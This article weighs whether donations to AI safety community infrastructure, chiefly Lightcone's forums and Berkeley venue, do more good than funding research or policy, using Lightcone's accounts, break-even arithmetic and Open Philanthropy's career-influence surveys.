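# Is community infrastructure a cost-effective use of AI safety funding?

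## What community infrastructure is, what it costs and who pays for it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Charitable donors fund a good deal of it. Much of their money goes to direct work (research on AI systems, or work on laws and policy). Some goes to community infrastructure, meaning the forums, venues, software and similar services that many people in the field share. People in the field disagree about whether that is money well spent. The disagreement centres on Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that runs two of the field's main forums and a large venue, and has published an unusual amount about its own costs.

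Infrastructure is easy to confuse with field-building, which brings people into a field or trains them. The two often operate in the same place. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, is field-building. In 2025 it booked Lightcone's venue, which is infrastructure, for five months. A paper that a MATS fellow wrote there would be direct work.

### Four kinds of infrastructure

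The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers post and criticise technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. It grew out of LessWrong, a discussion site that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and that was almost inactive by 2016. Oliver Habryka, who now runs Lightcone, rebuilt the site's software and relaunched it in late 2017, and his team added the Alignment Forum in 2018. According to Lightcone's funding appeal on Manifund, a site where projects ask donors for grants, the code is open source and other communities run their own forums on it, including the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

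Lighthaven is a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley that hosts conferences, training programmes and resident researchers. Lightcone Infrastructure bought the property, a hotel, for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million more on renovation, according to its appeal to donors for 2025, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

The clearest cost figures for shared research software come from biology. Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) announced $10.1 million over two years for 18 projects that maintain widely used open source tools in the life sciences. That averages roughly $280,000 per project per year for software that many laboratories depend on but no single laboratory has much reason to pay for.

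Grantmaking software is a less familiar kind of community infrastructure. Lightcone Commons is a platform where several funders can read the same applications, follow the advice of the same evaluators and split the cost of the grants they agree on. It uses the S-Process, which Lightcone helped to build for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the grantmaking vehicle of the investor Jaan Tallinn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed on as an evaluator for the first round, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (written as thezvi) that each participant draws a curve showing how much they value each additional dollar given to each applicant. The participants then take turns, and on each turn the money goes to the opportunity that person still values most. Funders have distributed over $100 million through earlier versions of the software.

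Lightcone uses the word "infrastructure" more broadly. In its appeal for 2025, it acknowledges that this is "a big fuzzy word" and includes conferences, retreats, and the work of noticing and fixing bad incentives in the community. In 2025 its staff also built the websites for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, and for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Each website serves a single project, so they don't fit the definition used here well. But a donor can't easily fund only the forum, so a gift to Lightcone supports all of its work, of which infrastructure is the largest part.

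### What "the next dollar" means

The question is whether the next dollar given to infrastructure does more than the next dollar given to research or policy. Most critics of infrastructure spending would grant that forums and venues are useful, but that is a broader question.

Suppose a town library costs $100,000 a year to run and lends 50,000 books in that time. The average cost is $2 a loan. The librarian asks for another $10,000 a year to open on Sundays, and expects this to bring 1,000 extra loans. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of each extra loan, is $10. The library as a whole can therefore be a bargain even if Sunday opening is poor value.

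Next suppose that 600 of the Sunday loans go to people who would otherwise have borrowed on Saturday. Economists call this displacement, because those loans have only moved. The counterfactual impact of the $10,000, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is 400 loans at $25 each. The same reasoning applies to the whole library, because some of its readers would drive to the next town if it closed.

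Dividing everything a forum has achieved by everything it has cost gives an average, but a donor needs to know what extra money would buy and how much of that would have happened anyway. Someone else might have provided the service, or another funder might have paid for it. If another funder would have filled the gap, the real effect of a gift is whatever that funder does with the money it saved. Any comparison with research and policy groups should also use their marginal projects, some of which are worse than the group's average.

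### Lightcone's accounts

In 2025 Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and clients paid about $3.2 million to use it. Donations covered the difference of about $400,000. LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects earn little and used about $1.7 million more. Lightcone also had to pay $1 million in interest deferred from the year before.

| Lightcone in 2025 | Approximate amount |
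|---|---|
| Lighthaven, expenses | $3.6 million |
| Lighthaven, revenue from clients | −$3.2 million |
| LessWrong and other projects, net | $1.7 million |
| Interest deferred from 2024 | $1.0 million |
| Met by donations | $3.1 million |

Nearly a third of the year's donations therefore went to paying an old interest bill. Comparing Lightcone's 2025 achievements with its 2025 donations makes it look more expensive than it would in a normal year, but leaving out interest altogether understates what the venue costs. Before interest, Lighthaven ran a surplus of about $600,000. Its expenses include around $300,000 of property tax, from which Lightcone has applied for an exemption. If the exemption is granted, the refund would bring the venue close to breaking even after interest for 2025.

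That near-balance depends on a few clients. MATS alone brought in about $1.2 million, more than a third of the venue's revenue, and was due to move its next summer programme to a space of its own. Lightcone lowered its 2026 forecast because of the departure, but still expected revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 that year. In the long run it expects to earn more without MATS, which paid less per day than almost any other client. That may well be right, but Lightcone is forecasting its own revenue.

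The forum's costs, by contrast, are mostly for programmers and moderators. An earlier budget in the Manifund appeal put LessWrong and related online work at $1.4 million a year, with $1.3 million for core staff and $100,000 for hosting and software subscriptions. The value of further funding for LessWrong therefore depends mostly on what another year of the staff's work adds to a site whose users write nearly all of the content for free.

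In its appeal for 2026 funding, Lightcone said that below $1.4 million it expected to close, sell Lighthaven, and find another home for LessWrong's content. At $1.4 million it would survive by borrowing against a property it owns next door, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and perhaps $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income. At $2 million it would continue as before and add one major project and one or two staff. Its target was $3 million. Money above $2 million would go to further projects and to reserves, which covered less than a month of spending when the appeal went out.

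The value of an extra dollar depends on which of these levels the appeal reaches. If it raises only $1.3 million, the next $100,000 may decide whether Lightcone survives, and its value is then close to the average value of everything Lightcone does. At $2.5 million, the same sum pays for reserves or a new experiment. An early donor doesn't know which of the two they are paying for.

The floor may also be less firm than it sounds. A year earlier, Lightcone asked for $3 million so that it could make two interest payments. The campaign raised only a little over $2 million, but Lightcone did not default. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker, gave it more money in the middle of the year, and it had a loan in reserve that it never had to take. An organisation in that position has every reason to describe its floor honestly, but it can't know what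 funding will arrive later.

The appeal for 2026 seems to have raised enough for survival but not for business as usual. In June 2026 the counter on Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, on the donation platform Every.org, stood at $1,457,155, slightly above the survival level and about $540,000 short of the $2 million goal for business as usual. The counter probably omits gifts made by other routes, such as those from British and German donors, so the true total should be higher. As of late 2026, Lightcone does not seem to have published a final figure or opened a new campaign. It was solvent enough to launch Lightcone Commons in July.

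### Who pays, and who stopped

Private individuals have only recently become the source of most of Lightcone's donations. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years. That is about $1.5 million a year, half of what Lightcone received from all donors in 2025. The larger grant, of $2.59 million, supported LessWrong and exploratory work, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) later stopped funding LessWrong too, after Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money it distributes, decided to stop funding this area.

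The other large backer Lightcone lost was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate sought repayment from Lightcone, and the two sides settled. Tallinn helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement as an advance on his future giving. Until $1.29 million of that advance is worked off, Lightcone receives only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends for it. The fund therefore matched donations to Lightcone's 2026 appeal at 12.5%, half the 25% rate in Lightcone's application.

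The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the one large institution that still pays for Lightcone's work. Lightcone estimates that about half of the fund's evaluators have usually had to recuse themselves from its application because they are friends with its staff. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave Lightcone a grant in 2025, but Lightcone does not expect it to give another under new leadership. Newer sources of AI safety money, such as the programme of the British research agency ARIA and the grants that AI companies offer, pay only for research. Some of the difficulty in funding infrastructure therefore comes from rules about what grants may cover, and a donor can learn little from those rules about whether the infrastructure is worth having.

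### Infrastructure's share of AI safety money

For comparison, the field's biggest funder, Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million in 2025 across technical AI safety, security and field-building, according to a list of AI safety funders on Manifund. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in the same year, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million to 89 organisations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns 86% of that, or about $29 million, to AI, based on a brief look at each organisation's website.

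Together these three come to about $440 million. The total is rough because it leaves out smaller funders and may count some grants twice where one funder's money passes through another. The *AI safety funder bulletin* also relies on Coefficient Giving's public grants and gives no total for the grants Coefficient Giving keeps private.

Nobody appears to have worked out what share of the total goes to infrastructure, and the funders' own categories don't show it, since Coefficient Giving's figure combines field-building with research. Lightcone's $3.1 million in donations equals about 0.7% of the $440 million. Infrastructure as a whole must receive more than that, because there are other shared offices, venues and tools, but there is no good basis for estimating how much more. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a single research organisation,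 obtained commitments in 2025 worth about ten times Lightcone's donations for the year, although commitments can run over several years and FAR.AI does some field-building of its own.

The total is growing quickly. The running figure on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and Macroscopic Ventures, another funder, plans to donate $100 million this year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give between $20 million and $40 million, about what it gave before, so most of the growth is at institutions that do not fund Lightcone. Far more money may follow as employees of AI companies sell their shares. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of roughly $370 billion in new philanthropic assets and considers how much would be left for AI safety, given what donors can sell, how fast they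 give and which causes they choose.

Lightcone Commons is in part a bet on that money. Funders who use it pay a fee of 5% of their grants, with 2 percentage points going to the evaluators and 3 to Lightcone. Mowshowitz reported an expected first round of about $20 million. That would bring Lightcone about $600,000 before running costs, or 30% of the $2 million it says it needs from donors in an ordinary year.

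## The argument that infrastructure multiplies other work, and the case for research or policy instead

Lightcone needs about $2 million from donors in an ordinary year, and most of that money pays for neither research nor policy work. The case for funding it is that shared services help other people do their work. If a forum makes a thousand researchers slightly more productive, the combined gain may be larger than what the same money would achieve if spent on salaries. The private donor Michael Dickens (2024), in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, accepts this reasoning. He describes LessWrong as "upstream of a large quantity of AI safety work" and thinks Lightcone can make good use of more money. But he planned to give his $40,000 to groups that build support for regulating AI, because he thinks policy work does several times more good per dollar.

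### Why users don't pay for a forum

A forum is close to what economists call a public good. Reading a post doesn't use it up, and people who have never contributed can read it as easily as people who have.

Suppose 200 organisations each spend $1 million a year on AI safety, and a forum makes each of them 2% more productive. The forum is worth $20,000 a year to each organisation and $4 million in total. If it costs $2 million a year, the field is better off with it. But no single organisation has reason to pay more than $20,000, and each does better by paying nothing and hoping the others keep the site open. Lightcone could charge for access, but an extra reader costs almost nothing to serve, and a fee would drive away some people who would have learned something or written something useful.

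Lighthaven differs from a public good because two conferences can't use the same hall on the same weekend, and Lightcone can refuse anyone who doesn't pay. Clients' fees cover most of its costs, roughly as one would expect if most of the benefit goes to the people who book it. The public-goods argument for donating to the venue applies only to the benefits that reach other people, such as when a researcher later builds on an idea that two guests had over lunch.

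This explains why users don't pay, but it is a weaker explanation of why donors don't. A funder that supports the whole field cares about the whole benefit, so Coefficient Giving, as the field's biggest funder, in theory had more reason than anyone to pay for a forum that helps its grantees. After Good Ventures left the area, funding the forum fell to smaller donors, each of whom can hope that somebody else will pay.

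### How large the gain must be

Let C be the infrastructure's annual cost, and R the annual spending of the field that uses it. Let v be the value the field produces per dollar, measured in whatever the donor cares about, such as reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Let a be the value per dollar of the best alternative, such as a research grant or a policy campaign.

Without the infrastructure, the field produces R × v. If the infrastructure raises output by a fraction m, it adds m × R × v. The same money given to the alternative would have added C × a. Infrastructure is the better choice when m × R × v is greater than C × a. Dividing both sides by R × v gives the break-even condition:

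m > (C/R) × (a/v)

With illustrative values of C = $2 million and R = $200 million, the infrastructure must raise output by more than 1% if the alternative is only as good as the field's average spending (a = v). For someone who works 40 hours a week, that equals 24 extra minutes of work a week. If the alternative is five times as good, the infrastructure must raise output by more than 5%, or two hours a week.

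These low thresholds, which account for much of the multiplier argument's appeal, assume that the whole gain would disappear along with the infrastructure. If LessWrong closed, some of its writers would presumably move to blogs, group chats and other forums (a later section covers the evidence). If those substitutes would supply 80% of the benefit, only a fifth of m is a real gain, so m has to be five times as large to meet the same threshold. If, in addition, only half of the field's money goes to people who use the service, the required gain among those people doubles.

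| Gain needed among users, with C = $2 million and R = $200 million | Alternative as good as the field's average | Alternative five times as good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing would replace the service | 1% | 5% |
| Substitutes would supply 80% of the benefit | 5% | 25% |
| The same, and only half of the field's spending benefits | 10% | 50% |

If somebody in the field would spend $1 million a year on a replacement forum, closing the original saves only $1 million, and the thresholds in the second row fall to 2.5% and 12.5%. A forum also takes up its readers' time, which raises the benefit it has to provide. Someone who spends two hours of a 40-hour week reading posts has 38 hours left, and unless the reading is part of the job, those hours have to become about 5% more productive just to make up for the lost time.

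The condition also applies to expansion, with the extra cost in place of C and the extra gain in place of m. Lightcone's target for 2026 is $1 million more than it needs in an ordinary year. To meet the condition, that extra $1 million would have to raise the output of a $200 million field by a further 0.5% if a = v, or by 2.5% if the alternative is five times as good. A donor can easily believe that a forum as a whole meets the condition but doubt that its next set of features does.

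Jaan Tallinn's giving provides a real example of the ratio C/R. Tallinn reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* that his donations funded $51 million of grants that year, plus $2.0 million for administration and the development of philanthropic software, so C/R was about 4%. The obvious alternative was more grants of the same kind, so a and v are roughly equal, and the overhead was worth paying for if it made the grants at least 4% better. Some of it paid for administration that no grantmaker can avoid, so the software alone could justify its cost with a smaller improvement.

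### The policy-first reply

Dickens explains his preference for policy with an example whose numbers he describes as made up. In the example, there are ten categories of AI safety work, and Lightcone makes each of them 20% better. A donation to average work produces 1 point of value, and a donation to well-directed policy work produces 5. A donation to Lightcone is then worth 2 points (0.2 in each category), which is more than a donation to the average AI safety organisation but less than one to a good policy group.

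For Lightcone to draw level, it would have to make every category 50% better. The answer shifts somewhat if policy is itself one of the ten categories. Nine categories at 1 point and one at 5 add up to 14 points, so a 20% improvement is worth 2.8, and the break-even improvement falls to about 36%. (If 1 point is the average with policy already included, the total stays at 10 and the original answer stands.)

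The bigger problem is that Dickens treats one donation as if it bought the whole 20% improvement. He compares everything Lightcone does with one donation to a policy group, and never says what either costs. His arithmetic fits the break-even condition only if C/R is one-tenth, which would mean that Lightcone costs as much as an entire category of AI safety work. Lightcone is much smaller than that. If C/R is 1% and the policy group is five times as good as average, the break-even improvement is 5%, and Dickens's own figure of 20% is four times that.

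The 20% is as much of a guess as everything else in the example, so this doesn't settle the matter in Lightcone's favour. A 20% gain is equivalent to an extra working day every week for everyone in the field, which is a lot to expect from a website and a venue. If substitutes would supply 80% of that gain, Lightcone adds only 4%, and policy is again slightly better.

Dickens also says that he might give to Lightcone if he were very uncertain which kind of work was best, since it helps many kinds at once. That is reasonable, but uncertainty is a weaker argument for infrastructure than it seems, because a donor who doesn't know which categories are best could also spread the money across all ten and get average results. Uncertainty therefore lowers a to about v, and infrastructure still has to clear its 1% threshold.

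### Is policy work five times as good?

Dickens also built a rough numerical model, which gives policy a smaller advantage over technical research, about three to one. He compares a donation to a vote. A vote matters only if the election would otherwise be tied, and a donation to research matters only if total spending ends up close to what is needed to solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). His median guesses are that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world will spend $1 billion. Both guesses are so uncertain that the two amounts could turn out to be close, so a donation to research has some value, but he thinks policy has more.

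The result depends heavily on how hard alignment is. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, the ratio passes 1,000 to one. If there is close to an even chance that researchers solve alignment without government intervention, the ratio falls below one, which favors research. In the example above, a ratio of three puts the threshold for infrastructure at 3%. At 1,000 to one, infrastructure would have to multiply the field's output elevenfold, and a donor who accepts that ratio should not fund forums. Dickens acknowledges that he chose policy before building the model and would have adjusted the model if its result had contradicted that choice.

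Dickens has since made a fuller case in a 2025 report commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities. He argues mainly that "implementation", such as drafting bills and briefing officials, is neglected. The report's summary cites quick estimates that this work gets less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, based on LinkedIn data, that three people research AI governance for every one who advocates for it. If returns diminish as funding grows, the next dollar should do more in the activity that has less money.

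That inference holds only if advocacy has a realistic chance of working. Dickens thinks it does. Polls show public support for regulating AI, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, before the governor vetoed it in 2024. He takes how close the bill came to becoming law as a sign that advocacy can succeed. He concedes that advocacy can backfire, and that some people he respects believe it does so by default, though he doesn't understand why they believe this. His own review of protests found that peaceful ones tend to increase public support. He wrote the report in three months and has no background in policy.

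By November, Dickens (2025) had grown more confident in a pause, but he still preferred advocating for one mostly on intuition. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he says he doesn't expect campaigns to pause AI development to succeed, but every other plan looks worse to him, though he has no strong argument for this.

### What policy money has bought

The factor of three or five would be easier to trust if someone had compared policy groups' spending with its results. Public sources mostly report one or the other. Dickens's reviews from 2024 and 2025 give budgets or grants for some groups and achievements for others.

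| Group | Money | Results that Dickens reports |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $105 million from Open Philanthropy | Said to have political influence, but he found no visible benefit from it |
| Center for AI Safety | About $10 million from two funders | Drafted the first version of SB 1047; organised a statement on AI risk that major figures in AI signed |
| Center for AI Policy | $1.6 million target for 2025 | Proposed model legislation |
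| Encode | Not given | Co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| ControlAI | Not given | Persuaded UK politicians to support its statement on AI risk |
| PauseAI US | Not given | Organised letters to Congress against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation |

SB 53, a California bill on the safety policies of AI companies, is the most concrete success among them. Unlike the earlier SB 1047, it became law. Encode co-sponsored the bill, but the state legislator Scott Wiener carried it, and nobody has estimated how likely it was to pass without Encode's work. Dickens considers it a step in the right direction but far too weak to prevent extinction. To judge cost-effectiveness, a donor would need to know the cost of the campaign, how much it changed the bill's chances and the value of the law, but none of these figures is available.

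The rest of the record is also hard to convert into a return per dollar. Dickens notes early successes at PauseAI US but says he can't judge how important they were. Its protests had no large visible effect in the year after he funded them, which he counts as weak evidence against them. He thinks the Center for AI Safety's statement helped make extinction from AI a respectable subject, but the $10 million covers much more than the statement, including technical research and computing power for other researchers.

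Dickens gives his lowest rating to the most expensive group in the table, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He would not fund it, and he suspects that its work on how the US military can use AI does harm. Even on his account, then, only well-directed policy work is five times better than average, and the donor has to find it.

Good policy organisations are hard to identify. When Dickens did his 2024 review, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended seven AI policy organisations. They included his three least favourite of all those he reviewed. At least one side is badly wrong about those three, and a donor without expertise can't easily tell which. Someone who believes a good policy group is worth 5 points, but has an even chance of picking one that achieves nothing, should put 2.5 into the formula. The threshold for infrastructure is then 2.5%,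 before any allowance for substitutes.

### The research-first view

Supporters of research have a different view of where the outcome will be decided. Under Dickens's 2024 post, a commenter whom others call Scott, apparently the blogger Scott Alexander, argued that the most important factor is how much alignment work the big AI companies do when AI progress is fastest. He imagines executives deciding whether to assign 10% or 20% of their AI systems to alignment research. Their choice may depend on whether they see alignment as a serious subject or as a cause championed by their political enemies. A campaign that wins several modest laws but loses the executives' goodwill could leave everyone worse off.

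He argued for activism that achieves a lot relative to the goodwill it uses up, and for groundwork for a pause campaign later, when the danger is more obvious, rather than for research grants as such. But if he is right that alignment research inside the companies decides the outcome, policy work has less of an advantage, and places where company staff and outside researchers argue with each other become more valuable.

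The exchange is a small example of what a forum can do. Dickens posted his plans on the EA Forum before making most of the donations and asked readers to change his mind. Someone who appears to be Dickens replied that the comment had made him more uncertain. He also published the post on his own website and invited emails, so some of this could have happened without the forum.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a more general argument for direct research in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argued that specialist research is worth more when the danger is close, because someone who studies a distant threat may pick the wrong problem or solve it with tools that will soon be obsolete. Ord thought it plausible that research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He therefore recommended spending the next decade, until 2024, on growth,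 training and deciding what to work on, and then moving towards research on specific risks.

Infrastructure compares much better with research than with policy, because most of the work it multiplies is research. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year, a round figure that the later section on research-years examines. A field that spends $200 million a year then employs 1,000 researchers, and another $2 million would hire ten more. A forum would match those ten by raising everyone's output by 1%. It would need to raise output by less than that if the ten new hires are less productive than existing researchers, which is likely when funders hire the best candidates first.

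A donor can reverse this by finding a research project that is far better than average and short of money. Dickens doubts that he could do so. The UK's AI Security Institute, Open Philanthropy and others were all inviting research proposals in 2025, and their staff know more about the subject than most private donors. For someone without that knowledge, a is unlikely to be much above v. The main doubt about infrastructure is then whether it raises research output by even 1% after subtracting the effect of substitutes and the time spent reading.

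### Models of growth and direct work

*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models how a movement should divide its resources between raising awareness, improving attitudes, and direct work. In the model, people differ in how much they know about the movement and how favourably they see it. Cotton-Barratt concludes that effects on growth should weigh heavily in a young movement's choices, because early recruits have many years to contribute and recruit others, but that direct work is usually better once a movement is fairly mature.

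AI safety is hard to place on this scale. Its funding is growing fast, as is typical of a young movement, but it already has hundreds of millions of dollars a year and established organisations. This reasoning also applies only loosely to infrastructure, because recruitment compounds as new members bring in more members, while a better forum mainly makes existing people more productive. A forum still becomes more valuable as the field grows. If the field's spending doubles and the forum serves the newcomers equally well at no extra cost, the 1% threshold falls to 0.5%. That may overstate the benefit for LessWrong, since many newcomers work inside AI companies or governments and may have most of their discussions there.

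Cotton-Barratt also argues that in areas without an established record, good direct work can be one of the best ways to build a movement, because it shows outsiders that something useful can be done. A strong research result or a successful bill can attract people and money as a side effect, and a fair estimate should include that.

A later project treats the problem as one of investment over time. In *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, Sempere and Trammell set out to replace the intuition that mostly guides how the effective altruism movement uses its money and labour. The project's draft paper, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere 2020), plots results over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. Those horizons suit a movement that expects to last for centuries, but are little help to a donor who thinks the important decisions about AI will come within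 ten years.

### How short timelines change the comparison

Much of the dispute depends on how soon AI will transform the world. Short timelines weaken the case for slow growth. They weaken the case for infrastructure less, because a running forum produces benefits quickly. A post that saves a researcher a week of work this month is useful even if AI transforms the world in two years.

New infrastructure, by contrast, can take years to justify its cost. Suppose a software tool costs $2 million to build and then raises the output of a $200 million field by 0.5%, which is worth $1 million of average work each year. The tool would need two years of use to match the value of spending the $2 million on average work, and ten years to match work five times as good. A donor who expects a crisis in 2029 could therefore sensibly fund LessWrong's continued operation but not a second campus.

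Funders and researchers may also have reason to plan for different AI timelines. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note by two authors identified as Mia and Will, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimate that the future is worth more if this happens in 2035 than in 2027, assuming that humans keep control either way. Mia's figures imply that work aimed at 2027 is the better choice only if it can reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 29% more than work aimed at 2035, and Will's figures imply 54% more. They think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to do this. They suggest that funders focus on dates nearer to 2035, because few projects can absorb very large sums at short notice. They describe the work as rough and say that several of the underlying probabilities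 are guesses.

One of their reasons is that they expect a shortage of skilled people more than a shortage of money if AI arrives soon, since there won't be time to train new researchers. There would then be few good candidates for extra research grants, so *a* would fall. Making existing researchers more productive would be one of the few useful ways left to spend money. This favors infrastructure only if infrastructure does raise their productivity, but it means that short timelines can lower the threshold as well as raise it.

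Dickens draws the opposite lesson and puts policy advocacy first. He says the ideal approach to AI policy would be to spend 10 to 20 years on research, reach a consensus and then campaign for it, but there probably isn't time. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) offers some support for acting early. It argues that the field may neglect scenarios in which AI comes soon, even if they are unlikely, because nobody will be able to go back and prepare for them.

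Advocacy is also slow. Campaigners have to win over legislators, the bill has to survive a veto, and companies then get time to comply. Dickens says SB 53 would not come fully into effect until 2030. He cites forecasts of a 25% to 75% chance of transformative AI within five to ten years, so a law on that schedule could arrive after the systems it is meant to govern. A policy group that can change what governments or companies do within a year or two is much more plausibly several times as good as average than one whose plan depends on a long series of bills.

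## Surveys of what helped people into AI safety work

To use the break-even condition, a donor needs some idea of how much a forum helps its readers. Open Philanthropy tried to find out by surveying people in 2020 and 2023 about what had helped them. Lightcone has used both surveys to argue that it gives donors good value.

The surveys mostly compare LessWrong with other ways of bringing people into the field, such as careers advice, student groups and conferences. They also cover a few research organisations, but respondents rated what those organisations had done for their careers, not the value of the research. The answers are therefore of some use to a donor choosing between a forum and a student group, but of very little use to one choosing between a forum and a policy campaign.

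### The 217 respondents

The 2020 survey ran from September to November and was open only to people Open Philanthropy invited. Its advisers suggested people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good for the long-run future. Many of these people worked on AI risk, on preventing engineered pandemics, or on expanding the effective altruism movement, so the survey covered more than AI safety. Advisers were meant to suggest someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop a hypothetical magical force from barring that person from the field.

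Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. Each respondent could take $200 or have Open Philanthropy give it to charity. The questionnaire probably took about three hours, an hour more than Open Philanthropy had told them to expect.

About 90% of those invited replied, so there is little reason to worry that only enthusiasts took part. The invitation list is a bigger problem, because some of the advisers worked for organisations the survey asked about. Respondents also knew that a major funder would see their names next to their answers.

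Open Philanthropy then weighted each respondent by its guess at how much good their career would do. One adviser proposed weights for all 217 people, many of whom they didn't know, and the other advisers corrected the ones they disagreed with. Most weights were below 100 and a few were much larger, so a handful of people can change the weighted results a lot. The main results barely changed when Open Philanthropy dropped the lowest-weighted 30% or so of respondents, but that is weak reassurance because those people had little effect on the weighted results anyway. Dropping the top few would have been a better test.

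The weights also depend on what the person setting them thinks is good for the world. OpenAI did much better with weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and credit their employer. Someone who thinks OpenAI has made AI more dangerous would give some of those careers a negative weight, and the same answers would then count against the company.

### How impact points work

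Respondents rated 34 influences, which were organisations, written works, and discussion platforms such as forums and local groups. Open Philanthropy converted each rating into a number:

| Rating | Value |
|---|---|
| Helped a lot | +10 |
| Helped | +3 |
| Slightly helped | +1 |
| Slightly hindered | −1 |
| Hindered | −3 |
| Hindered a lot | −10 |

A respondent could use each of the two extreme ratings at most three times. Someone with mixed feelings could tick several boxes for one influence, and Open Philanthropy took the average. A person who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" therefore contributed (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. To get an influence's weighted impact points, Open Philanthropy multiplied each person's rating by that person's weight and added up the results:

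weighted impact points = sum over respondents of (weight × rating)

One respondent with a weight of 60 who ticked "helped a lot" adds 600 points, as many as ten respondents together who each have a weight of 20 and ticked "helped". The scale of 1, 3 and 10 is a choice, and a flatter one would favour influences that help many people a little.

Open Philanthropy also measured impact in three other ways.

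| Metric | Did respondents see the list of 34 first? | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Impact points | Yes | Effects of every size, including harm |
| Top influences | Yes | The three influences that helped most |
| Top factors | No | The four things that helped most, from anywhere in the person's life |
| Free-text mentions | No | Any mention in the open questions, whatever the size of the effect |

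Showing respondents the list made a large difference to the rankings. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the two metrics where respondents had seen the list, and 13th or 15th on the two where they hadn't. Local effective altruism groups fell from first or joint first without the list to fourth or seventh with it. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth had named one influence among the most important things in their lives and then preferred a different one once they saw the list. This may be because people who see a familiar name answer whether they like the organisation instead of whether it helped them.

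Open Philanthropy saw no good reason to prefer any one metric and suggested giving all four about equal weight. The cost figures Lightcone quotes use only impact points, so whatever distortion the list caused also affects those figures.

### LessWrong's place in the results

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose reports that he and his colleague Claire Zabel concluded from the 2020 answers that seven influences did well on nearly every metric: the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), local and university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. LessWrong was in a second tier with OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. These three matched or beat the top group on some metrics but did worse on others.

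The tiers take no account of size or cost, so a small organisation in the second tier could still be good value for money. The best influences earned about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. These differences were smaller than expected, as Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would have over 100 times the impact of the rest.

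The top-factors metric is the best guide to how much any of this mattered in absolute terms, because it compares LessWrong with everything else in a person's life. Respondents made 867 listings. About 62% were things like a supportive family or an open-minded temperament, or were too general to attach to one organisation, work or person. Discussion platforms, a category that includes forums and all local and university groups, received about a tenth of the other 38%, or roughly 4% of all listings. This probably understates the effect of forums, since a respondent who met a mentor through LessWrong would presumably have listed the mentor.

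The metrics also don't show how a forum helps somebody into the field. One explanation, from Lightcone Infrastructure, is that learning about alignment became much faster. Lightcone estimates that a newcomer in 2017 needed over 200 hours to understand the field from public writing, if they could do it at all, and that by 2020 the best posts on LessWrong had cut this to 20 or 30 hours. That would save each newcomer about a month of full-time work. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, said that an explanatory post on the forum was a major reason he came to work on the research programme it described. Lightcone chose these testimonies, but they describe a specific and plausible benefit to newcomers.

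### Dollars per impact point

After the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy estimated what several organisations had spent for each weighted impact point. Lightcone Infrastructure published five of these estimates in its appeal for 2025.

| Organisation | Dollars per weighted impact point |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented school students | $9 |
| LessWrong since its relaunch | $46 |
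| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| CEA, including the EA Forum | $223 |
| CFAR | $273 |

Only the ratios between these figures are meaningful, because if Open Philanthropy had multiplied everyone's weight by ten, every price would be a tenth as high. On this measure, LessWrong's points cost about half as much as those of 80,000 Hours and a fifth as much as CEA's.

Open Philanthropy chose the organisations in the table partly by whether it could easily get their budgets, and Lightcone removed one, which had done worse than LessWrong, at that organisation's request. The table omits the Future of Humanity Institute and the university groups, although both did well on more metrics than LessWrong did. LessWrong's second place out of five is therefore weak evidence of where it would rank among all 34 influences.

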